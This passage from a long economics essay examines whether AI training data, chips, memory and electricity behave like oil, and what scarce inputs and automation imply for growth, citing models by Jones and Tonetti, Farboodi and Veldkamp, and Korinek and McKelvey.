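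But firms may not want to share their data, because it could help a competitor replace them. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm that sold all its data would face an extra 20 per cent risk each year of losing its market to a newcomer. The table shows what happens in their main example under different rules. Welfare depends on both what people consume and how much privacy they lose, so even the best outcome involves sharing only some of the data.

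| Rule | Data shared with other firms | Welfare compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 40% |

In the last row, sharing roughly doubles output per person even though η is only 0.06, because the example has about 100,000 firms and sharing gives each of them tens of thousands of times as much data. This assumes that every firm's data is useful to every other firm, but a carmaker would learn little from a bakery's sales. Jones and Tonetti say that the model fits a single industry better than a whole economy, and they offer the numbers only as an illustration. The model also leaves out the cost of dealing with millions of separate owners, which would be a serious obstacle to buying web text from the people who wrote it.

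The point about hoarding doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If two airlines each need a barrel of oil, somebody has to produce two barrels, whereas two AI companies that need the same expert-written problems could share one set. Each company will probably pay for its own set anyway, to avoid helping the other.

Nonrivalry also makes an ordinary competitive market for data impossible. Jones and Tonetti had hoped to include competing data dealers in their model, but a dealer who could buy and sell at fixed prices would buy each dataset once and sell it an unlimited number of times.

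### What another text adds

Barrels of the same grade of oil are interchangeable, so traders can quote one price for Brent crude. The value of a text or dataset, however, depends on what data the developer already has.

A model can still learn from text it has already trained on. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training on repeated text with training on new text, using models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second pass over the same text was worth between 87 and 102 per cent as much as new text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about five passes with 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten with 300.

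A model benefits from reading a text twice, but a second copy has no value because the developer can reuse the first for free. Chai and Xiong found that repetition did more harm when a few texts accounted for most of it, as can happen on the web, where thousands of sites may carry the same legal notice. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that using Wikipedia text twice did only slightly worse than using twice as much unique text, but heavier repetition did much worse.

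Two texts can also duplicate each other without sharing a sentence. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, translated 1,000 web documents into Chinese, French and German and measured whether a document and its translation would change a model's parameters in similar ways. In weaker models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated English documents. They were much more alike in stronger models, so the same collection contains less new material for a stronger model.

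Kazdan and colleagues also compared 190 million documents with one another and found that near-duplicates became common much faster once a collection passed about ten million documents. In a synthetic collection, this happened at about one million. Their evidence that near-duplicates make large models worse is less direct, because they tested exact copies instead, which they describe as a worst case, and their biggest model had only 344 million parameters.

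Extra data is sometimes worth more to those who already have a lot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of search engines by Schaefer and Sapi, in which the value of one more observation rose with the amount already held. The same can be true of medical records. Prescription and hospital admission records are each of limited use alone, but someone who can link them may discover a side effect.

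An oil company can therefore add up the barrels in its fields and get a meaningful total. Adding up tokens is much less informative, because 300 trillion tokens could be worth far less than double what 150 trillion are worth, or occasionally more than double.

### If the supply stopped tomorrow

If the world's oil wells stopped producing tonight, prices would soar at once, and airlines, farms and chemical plants would soon have to cut back. The world uses about 100 million barrels a day, so the 8.2 billion barrels in storage before the Hormuz closure would have lasted about 80 days, even if people could have used every barrel.

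If all training data vanished and developers could never collect more, existing models would work just as well as before, because what they learned is stored in their parameters. They would still need chips and electricity for every answer, but not the text they had trained on. Training data is more like the bitumen in a road than the petrol in a car. If bitumen ran out, people could keep driving on existing roads until the surface wore away.

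The damage would come later, when developers tried to pre-train a new model and could not use human text. They could still use synthetic text and practice with checked answers, so progress would suffer most in subjects where only people can supply good examples.

Existing models would also go out of date. A model from 2026 would still be accurate on French grammar in 2036, but not on the current tax rules or the latest version of a programming tool. It could look these up when answering a question, but it would have to do so more and more often.

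An oil cut-off does the most damage at the start, and the damage eases as people find substitutes. The damage from a data cut-off would start near zero and grow slowly, so people would have years to look for substitutes before the worst of it.

### How fast knowledge ages

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) shows how to calculate how fast data loses its value when firms use it to predict something that keeps changing. In its model, a firm's knowledge is 1 divided by the expected squared error of its forecast. Suppose that error is 4, and the quantity the firm is predicting shifts randomly each year with a variance of 1. After a year without new data, the error rises to 5 and the firm's knowledge falls from 0.25 to 0.20, a loss of 20 per cent. If the error had started at 1, it would have risen to 2, and the firm would have lost half its knowledge.

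The general formula is:

yearly loss = 1 − 1/(ρ² + s × K)

K is the firm's knowledge, s is the variance of the yearly random shift, and ρ measures how much of this year's level carries over to the next. In the example, ρ is 1. Data depreciates faster when the world changes more and when the firm already knows more. Farboodi and Veldkamp contrast this with accounting rules, which write off all data over three years, or about 30 per cent a year, whether it describes where customers live or this morning's share trades.

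*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) assumes that AI training data never loses value because it goes into models that firms can copy. This is a reasonable approximation for data about grammar or arithmetic, but a poor one for data about news or software. Unlike such data, oil can stay underground for a century without getting worse.

### Why better predictions may not sustain growth

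Farboodi and Veldkamp also ask whether an economy could keep growing just by accumulating data. In their model, firms use data to predict the best way to make their product, and better predictions lead to better products.

A baker deciding how many loaves to bake faces a similar problem. Suppose demand varies unpredictably around a steady average, with a variance of 100. If she forecasts from the average of past days, her expected squared error is 200 after one day of records, 110 after ten days and 101 after a hundred. Going from one day to ten reduces the error by 90, while the next ninety days reduce it by only 9. The error can never fall below 100 because some of the variation is pure chance. This limit corresponds to E, the unavoidable error in the Chinchilla formula.

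Data can still have increasing returns for a young firm. Better predictions improve its product, which attracts more customers, who generate more data. A new firm may sell at a loss at first to start this cycle. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became profitable. But diminishing returns eventually dominate, and output levels off.

Farboodi and Veldkamp's "A Model of the Data Economy" concludes that data can't sustain growth if firms use it only to improve their forecasts. The exception would be a world where perfect forecasts made infinite output possible and nothing in the future was truly random. Growth can also continue if firms use data for research, because each discovery adds to the earlier ones instead of just bringing a forecast closer to perfect.

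The conclusion follows closely from the assumption that data only improves forecasts, which seems to fit a retailer better than an AI developer. A language model also learns by predicting, but a small reduction in its error can come with a new ability, such as proving theorems, and the value of a theorem does not obviously depend on how well the model predicts the next word. For AI, the exception for research may matter more than the main result. In *Data-Driven Automation*, where data lets machines take over more tasks, growth becomes explosive once the economy can also build more machines.

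### Data that nobody paid for

Hulten's theorem applies to an input only if its price equals the value of the last unit. Much training text cost developers almost nothing, but a price near zero can still meet this condition. Air costs a bakery nothing, and one more cubic metre would be worth nothing, so air's cost share of zero correctly reflects the value of extra air.

Suppose, however, that a mill gives every baker one free sack of flour a day and no other flour is for sale. Flour's cost share is also zero, but a baker with customers queuing would gladly pay for a second sack. Good web text is more like this flour, because developers can copy what exists for little more than the cost of crawling it but can't copy pages nobody has written. Data's cost share is therefore a poor guide to how much another trillion good tokens would add.

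The price of commissioned expert work is more informative than some other prices developers pay. A company can buy a little more or a little less of this work, so the price should be close to what the last batch is worth to the company. But that price doesn't measure the value of the web text that came free.

The $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay for using pirate libraries is a poor guide to a book's value as training data. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026 (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, says that Anthropic must destroy the files and that the company told the court none of them had been in the training data for its commercial models. The price therefore reflects what it cost to settle a claim of illegal copying.

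People also exchange data instead of money for services such as Gmail, an example Jones and Tonetti give in VoxEU's *Consumers should own their data*. Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that recorded prices in such exchanges are too low because they leave out the data that customers hand over. They estimate that American GDP should have been 3 to 6 per cent higher each year from 2003 to 2018. The estimate comes from fitting their model to figures such as GDP and companies' sales forecasts, so it depends on how accurate the model is. It also concerns records of customers and transactions, not the books and web pages that language models learn from.

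### How data can become rival in practice

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* points out that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Reading a text doesn't use it up, but using data can still reduce its value in several ways.

The clearest case is a test whose questions get into a model's training data. The model may remember the answers, so its score no longer measures what it can do, and the test is no longer useful for that model. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count this as a form of contamination, along with poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a dataset. Text written by models can also contaminate the web for everyone who later collects training data from it.

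Contracts can make data rival too. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), which proposes a way for companies to value their data, notes that an exclusive licence prevents everyone else from using the data. Even a non-exclusive licence may lose value each time the owner grants another. Farboodi and Veldkamp allow for this by assuming that a firm loses part of the value of any data it sells, because of privacy rules or because competitors catch up.

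Most of this rivalry affects the profits firms earn from data more than the data's usefulness. If ten developers license the same medical archive, none of them gains an advantage over the others, but all ten of their models get better at medicine. The exception is data that firms use only to take customers from each other. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that such data can be valuable to every firm that has it while adding nothing to the economy.

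Data loses value as it ages, but this isn't rivalry, because old tax rules go out of date whether or not anyone trains on them. Contamination most resembles using up oil, because the use itself does the damage. Unlike oil, though, data can be copied, and developers can limit contamination by keeping tests secret and saving copies of older web pages.

### What is left of the oil comparison

Data is valuable, but its value depends on the particular text and the collection it is part of. Developers have no benchmark like the Brent crude price for valuing the next trillion tokens.

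The claim about dependence is true for developers, who can't build a language model without data, but mostly false for users. A hospital or law firm could use a model for months without noticing that the training data had disappeared.

Training doesn't use up data, so the stock doesn't shrink as an oil field does. The supply of fresh text is growing more slowly than computing power, and some older text is going out of date. These trends can slow the improvement of AI, but they give no reason to expect a decline like the one that follows peak oil.

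Higher prices lead to new data, as Ferguson and Levin expected, at least when developers pay people to create it. The same money could produce much more if developers shared the results, but a company that pays for data to get ahead of its rivals has little reason to share it.

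## Chips, memory and electricity as scarce inputs

Chips, memory and electricity resemble oil more closely than training data does. Any number of companies can train on the same web page, but if one company uses a chip for an hour, nobody else can use it for that hour. Memory and electricity are rival in the same way. Developers pay for all three and need them to run a model as well as to train it.

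Of these inputs, electricity most resembles oil. If a data centre loses its power and its backup generators run out of fuel, every model in it stops. If the world's chip factories closed, the chips already installed would keep working for years, much as existing cars would if car factories closed. Companies could not add capacity, though, so prices would rise as demand grew. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, largely in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island could have a similar effect. It would be the closest equivalent in AI to closing the Strait of Hormuz.

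### What the economy spends on compute

No official statistic shows how much a country spends on AI compute. Some of the spending counts as cloud computing and some as software, and a company that owns its chips pays no rent on them. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, therefore estimated the total for the United States from electricity use.

One set of estimates of the value of AI chip time starts with projections of how much power AI data centres use, converts that power into hours of chip time, and multiplies the hours by the rent for each kind of chip. For example, if a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the centre can run about 71,000 chips. At a rent of $2 an hour per chip, a year of their time is worth about $1.25 billion. An alternative estimate from chip sales gave roughly the same totals.

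The table shows their figures for spending and compute, along with the share of American GDP and the price per unit calculated from them. One unit of compute is the equivalent of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| Year | Spending | Share of GDP | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Spending per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 0.13% | 1.1 million | $33,900 |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 0.3% | 3.4 million | $26,500 |
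| 2025 | $219 billion | 0.7% | 10.7 million | $20,500 |

By Hulten's theorem, losing 1 per cent of this compute in 2025 would have reduced American output by about 0.007 per cent. If American spending on compute grew as fast in 2026 as in 2025, it would reach about 1.7 per cent of GDP, close to crude oil's 1.8 per cent share of world GDP in 1972. The biggest buyers show little sign of slowing down. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

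Oil's share of GDP rose in the 1970s because oil became expensive. Compute's share rose fivefold in two years while the price of a unit fell by 40 per cent. Models also became far more useful in those two years, so companies would have wanted more compute even at the old price. Attributing the whole rise to the lower price would imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of around 4, which would make compute an excellent substitute for other inputs. But that estimate would include demand from new uses, so it wouldn't measure how well people could manage with less compute.

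The table also doesn't rule out a shortage, because a calculation can get cheaper with each new generation of chips even while there are too few chips to meet demand. Korinek and McKelvey assumed that the rent for each type of chip stayed constant, so the whole fall in price comes from the switch to newer chips. If a shortage had pushed up the rent on existing chips, their figures would not show it. They mention that compute prices were rising by 2026, and Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

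The share also mixes two kinds of spending. Korinek and McKelvey assume, for lack of better data, that half of the compute goes to answering users' questions and half to research and training. Customers can judge whether an answer was worth paying for, but the value of a training run depends on products that don't exist yet, so its price mostly reflects what companies and their investors expect.

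### The memory shortage of 2026

To produce a token, a chip has to read a large part of the model's parameters from memory. A leading model's parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes, so memory often limits how many people a chip can serve. AI chips use stacks of DRAM, the memory that phones and computers use for data they are working on. Making a gigabyte of these stacks takes roughly three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Data centres also buy a lot of NAND, the flash memory that phones use for storage.

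Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) summarises December forecasts from the market research firm IDC. AI orders and supply agreements had taken about half of the available capacity for both kinds of memory. IDC expected the average phone to cost 28.7 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025, and phone shipments to fall by 14 per cent. It expected the price to rise another 16.5 per cent in 2027 and shipments to fall a further 12.6 per cent. PC shipments were on course for similar falls.

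The rise in the average phone price overstates how much more a buyer pays for the same phone. According to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), the average rises partly because manufacturers pass on their costs and partly because fewer cheap phones are on sale. Suppose a shop sells five phones at $150 and five at $800, for an average of $475. If it can get only three of the cheap phones, the average rises to $556, although no phone has gone up in price.

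The fall in phone shipments mostly affects buyers of cheap phones. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. That fall of 353 million exceeds the whole market's fall of about 314 million, because shipments of phones above $200 would grow by about 5 per cent. Some of these phones, though, used to cost $180 and now cost $220.

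Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one. If a $150 phone contains $30 of memory and the price of memory triples, the manufacturer would pay another $60, or 40 per cent of the phone's price. For a $1,000 phone with $80 of memory, the increase would be $160, or 16 per cent. Apple and Samsung also had more money to get through the shortage, according to Lamba (2026), in *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*. IDC told Lamba that phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, would become "permanently uneconomical". It expects shipments of Android phones to fall by 15.8 per cent in 2027, and those of iPhones by 2.8 per cent.

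Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026) reports that memory makers chose whom to supply, and that AI and server orders earned them higher margins than phones did. AI companies could pay more because memory complements their other equipment. Without enough of it, processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each can't function. Phone makers had more ways to adjust. They dropped models that earned little and put less memory in others. Their customers could also wait another year to upgrade, since a working old phone is a fairly good substitute for a new one.

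Unlike oil, memory is limited by how many factories companies have. But a factory takes years to build, and memory makers had reason to be cautious after a glut caused heavy losses in 2023. Forecasters underestimated how long the shortage would last. In February 2026 IDC expected phone shipments to grow by 2 per cent in 2027 as memory prices settled. By December it expected no relief until the second half of 2028, because new capacity would go to AI and servers first. Another research firm, TrendForce, expects DRAM contract prices to start falling in early 2028 as slower growth in server shipments helps supply catch up, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

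So far the memory shortage has been a bigger problem for people who wanted a cheap phone than for AI companies. AI companies paid more for memory and could have built more if it had been plentiful. But as long as they can outbid other buyers, a market-wide shortage needn't be equally severe for them. They have less room to do this as their share of the market grows. A buyer that already takes half of the supply can at most double its purchases this way, and after that it has to wait for new factories.

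### Electricity and the queue for the grid

The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The projection comes from the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), which is based on policies that governments have announced. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Their share of the world's electricity use would rise from less than 2 per cent in 2025 to about 3 per cent in 2030.

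The world could generate this much extra power without great difficulty, but data centres need it soon and in particular places. The IEA found that delays in connecting to the grid are holding back growth, as are shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. The IEA doesn't expect all of them to be built. Developers often apply for connections in several places before choosing one, so applications exceed actual demand.

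Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, American AI data centres paid about $12 billion for power in 2025, a little over 5 per cent of what their compute was worth. If the price of power doubled, compute would cost only about 5 per cent more. The same increase would force an aluminium smelter, which may spend a third of its budget on electricity, to cut production or close. Data centres can therefore outbid many other users of power, much as they outbid phone makers for memory. But a developer can build a data centre in a year or two, while a new high-voltage line often takes much longer, even if the developer is willing to pay more for power.

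Companies that can't get enough power from the local grid can generate it on site, as xAI did with gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. They can also build where power is available, because sending a model's answers across the world is far easier than sending electricity. Newer chips also do more computation per kilowatt-hour. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, American AI compute grew almost tenfold between 2023 and 2025, while the electricity bill grew about fivefold. These methods save electricity or get it from elsewhere, but chips still can't run without it, so it remains an essential input.

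### Why cheaper AI can need more chips

Better software also reduces the number of chips needed for a given task. Korinek and McKelvey estimated the combined effect of better software and better chips using the lowest price for each level of performance on a marketplace for models. The price per token fell about 35-fold a year, but each year models used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer as the year before, so the price of an answer fell about 16-fold a year.

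*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. The rate depends partly on the benchmark and the level of performance that researchers track.

Whether such savings end the shortage of chips depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Suppose a law firm pays $16 to have a model check a contract, and has only its 100 most important contracts checked, for a total of $1,600. If each check then needs a sixteenth of the compute and the price falls to $1, the firm has all 2,000 of its contracts checked for $2,000 and uses 25 per cent more compute in total.

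The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were leading Britain to burn more coal. It doesn't happen with every input. When cars go twice as far on a litre of petrol, people don't usually drive twice as far, so petrol use falls. For AI, use has so far grown faster than costs have fallen. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on running models rose about 2.4-fold a year while the price of a given answer fell 16-fold, so the quality-adjusted quantity of AI output rose about 39-fold.

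Lower prices explain only part of that growth. Many customers move to a better model and give it longer tasks instead of buying last year's performance at a sixteenth of the price, and this uses much of the compute they would have saved. Demand for any one task is limited, though. Once the law firm checks every contract, the next price cut will reduce its use of compute unless the firm finds other uses for the model.

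People who don't need the latest AI abilities can already run models on their own computers instead of relying on data centres. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading models. But a computer that runs them needs plenty of memory, which the shortage has made more expensive.

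### Whether researchers can replace compute

AI companies also use compute to test ideas for better models. A company short of compute might hire more researchers, who could design experiments more carefully and discard bad ideas before testing them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well this works. The answer matters for whether AI could rapidly improve itself, because if AI systems could do researchers' work, a company would have a huge supply of research labour but no more chips.

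Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute. Their main estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, companies use about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute, so compute and labor are strong substitutes.

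They then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. The relevant price is now that of a full-size experiment. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the leading models need a hundred times as much of it, that price rises tenfold. In this version, their estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

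Both versions start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, the growing share implies that compute is a good substitute for researchers. If experiments were getting more expensive, companies must have kept paying because they had no good alternative, like the baker when the price of yeast doubled.

The data can't show which version is right, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went into research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed the same, but it may have changed a lot. As they acknowledge, the assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of full-size experiments for every company and year. The estimate then depends only on changes in headcount,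 and can't show what companies do when they can run more or fewer experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. By this estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as training, compared with a third as much under the other figure. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but a gap this large shows how little outsiders know about the split.

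The main estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. A different method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, although a σ below 1 makes compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes. In practice, that change matters less than the difference between 0.89 and zero. Suppose compute accounts for half the cost of research and a company gets unlimited researchers but no more compute. Under the CES formula, research output could rise at most roughly 300-fold with a σ of 0.89. It could only double with a σ of 0.5, and it wouldn't rise at all with a σ of zero.

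A company with many researchers and few chips could still make progress if it can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model. But if some ideas work only at full size, or fail only there, it will have to wait for compute to test those ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the two inputs account for equal shares of the cost, doubling the researchers alone would not speed up progress at a σ of zero, but would speed it up by 41 per cent at a σ of 1 and 47 per cent at 2.58. The managers' answers could therefore show whether σ is close to zero, but 1 and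 2.58 would be hard to tell apart even if the answers were accurate.

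## What scarce inputs mean for economic growth with AI

The CES formula can be used to calculate both the damage from losing part of an input and the gain from having more of it. If the input complements the others, that gain is limited, however plentiful the input becomes. If AI makes software, or office work in general, almost free, growth will depend largely on the work that stays expensive.

### Unlimited software

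In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford's business school, Jones (2026) said that infinite software would make people "just 2% richer", because software is about 2 per cent of GDP.

The calculation uses the same formula as for a shortage, except that x, the amount of the input relative to today, goes to infinity. When σ is below 1, the exponent on x is negative, so the term that contains x shrinks to zero. That leaves:

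y = (1 ÷ (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is software's share of GDP and y is output relative to today. For a small share, output rises by about s × σ/(1−σ), so the gain equals the share only if σ is 0.5. At that value, the economy resembles a job done one step at a time. If software takes 2 per cent of the time, making that step instantaneous shortens the job by 2 per cent.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the paper behind the talk, uses a σ of 0.3. At that value, unlimited software would add only 0.9 per cent.

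The table shows how quickly the ceiling rises with σ. The last column applies the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, assuming this work accounts for a third of GDP. The figures are multiples of today's output.

| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
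| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed. In practice, people whose work was automated would look for other jobs. If they and their equipment were just as productive elsewhere, then at σ = 0.3 the gain from unlimited software would be about 2.9 per cent instead of 0.9, and the gain from unlimited cognitive work would be nearly 80 per cent instead of 19. Equal productivity is a generous assumption, since an accountant who becomes an electrician may be less productive, but the gain from cognitive work could still exceed 19 per cent over decades as people change jobs.

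The calculation also covers only tasks that software already performs, such as running a payroll. If software takes on new tasks, such as the work of lawyers, the 2 per cent figure no longer applies.

### The evidence that tasks are complements

Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines mostly find a σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts the average at 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for their own σ, which measures how well the output of one task can replace the output of another, because the studies also include cases in which firms shift a task from people to machines. Including those cases makes workers and machines look easier to substitute for each other.

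Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of American business income that goes to computers. It fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent recently, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. One would expect such a fall if computers complement other inputs.

American spending on AI compute has instead grown as a share of GDP while compute got cheaper. This doesn't refute a low σ, because AI is also taking over new tasks, but it means twenty years of cheaper computers may be a poor guide to the effects of cheaper AI.

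### How automation raised productivity

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy produces its output from a large number of complementary tasks. They call these tasks weak links, because a task that the economy does badly caps total output, and more of the others can't make up for it. People or machines can do each task:

output of a task = machine productivity × machines + worker productivity × workers

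Within a task, a machine can fully replace a person, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a welder joins two panels for $1 and a robot does it for $1.10. The factory keeps the welder until the robot's cost falls to $1. Switching saves nothing at first, but the savings grow as robots keep improving, while welders hardly improve without better tools. On this account, the gains from automation come from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

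To measure this, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no official statistic records. They had ChatGPT's research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They also assumed that the tasks firms automate take at least as much labour, on average, as those they leave to people.

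They combined these estimates with official figures on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of workers and machines can't explain. TFP in private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept getting better machines for the tasks already automated. At least 87 per cent of the growth in TFP would have disappeared. The automated tasks would have become very cheap, and machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvements to the machines would have added almost nothing, because the work that people still did would have limited output.

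The 87 per cent figure depends on the value of σ. It falls to 57 per cent at a σ of 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent at 0.5, which means that productivity would have declined without further automation. A bigger worry is ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic measurement". If firms automated at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation had mattered much.

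### Two simulated futures

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, so output rises and funds more research.

They run the model with two sets of numbers. One continues the pattern of American private business, and in the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved faster. The table gives results from the March 2026 version, the latest full text, in which they warn that the numbers may change.

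| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement over people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | About 4% |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but not this century | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

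If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 would be 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. The figure was 19 per cent in an earlier version by Jones and Tonetti, and 15 per cent in the slides for Jones's May talk. Growth in the fast case also differs, reaching 13 per cent by 2040 in the slides rather than almost 10 per cent. These revisions are small compared with the gap between the two scenarios.

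Infinite income is impossible. The result means that the model's growth rate rises without limit, but a real economy would first run into constraints that the model omits, such as the supply of land and energy.

If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth doesn't explode in either case. It eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If past patterns continue, though, this requirement makes no visible difference to growth for about 75 years, so economists in 2090 might still be unable to tell from growth figures whether an explosion was coming.

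A rough formula in the paper shows what decides whether growth explodes:

feedback = (people's yearly improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ growth rate of output

The feedback measures how much an extra 1 per cent of output eventually adds to output per person through research and automation. When it is above 1, each round of growth sets off a bigger one. With past patterns, the figures are 0.5, 1.7 and 3 per cent, and the feedback is 0.98. If automation runs at computing's rate of 4 per cent, the feedback is about 2.1.

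So the cautious forecast is almost exactly on the dividing line. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same formula would give a feedback of 1.3. Growth still wouldn't explode soon, since even a feedback of 2 takes decades to do that in the simulation, but this sensitivity makes the long-run forecast much less secure than the one for 2060.

### The case for faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but objects to using it for forecasts. His objection, made to an earlier version, is that its parts would have been familiar to an economist ten years ago and contain little that is specific to AI.

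In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Coey instead expects researchers to concentrate on the tasks that are holding the economy back, because solving those can earn them the most. Directed technical change saved fuel after 1973 in the same way. The criticism is fair, but the historical automation rate already includes such efforts. Firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive work, and the tasks people still do are the ones that have been hard to automate. For growth to exceed the forecast, AI has to make this kind of research more successful than before.

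Coey points out that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. In the model, doubling research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 26 per cent, because new ideas get harder to find. If AI raised that to 41 per cent, the feedback, based on past patterns, would rise from just under 1 to more than 1.4. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so AI research can't speed up unless farming research does too. Whether AI research could speed up alone in reality depends partly on whether it has enough compute for experiments.

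Coey also suggests adding to the model digital workers, which companies could multiply by buying more computers. The disagreement here is smaller than it looks, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. Digital workers would therefore change the forecast mainly if they could do work that would otherwise have stayed human for decades.

General-purpose AI might automate many tasks at once. Engineers had to automate threshing, typing and welding one at a time, with a different machine for each. A system that can learn any task from examples and instructions might take over hundreds of them in a few years, and robots controlled by such a system could do the same for physical work. If capable general-purpose robots arrived around 2030, the long tail of human tasks in the historical data would end early. The remaining weak links would then be physical inputs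 such as power stations and factories, and it would hardly matter how low σ had been between human and machine tasks.

Jones agrees that growth could accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but he expects that takeover to take a long time. His example is self-driving cars, which finished a desert race in 2005 and two decades later had still not replaced most drivers. The delay is good evidence of how long single-purpose machines take to replace workers, but weaker evidence for general-purpose machines. Even so, a robot that rewires old buildings would face similar problems with rare situations, safety and cost.

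*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a recent growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks, provided machines take over tasks fast enough.

### How coal loosened the limit set by land

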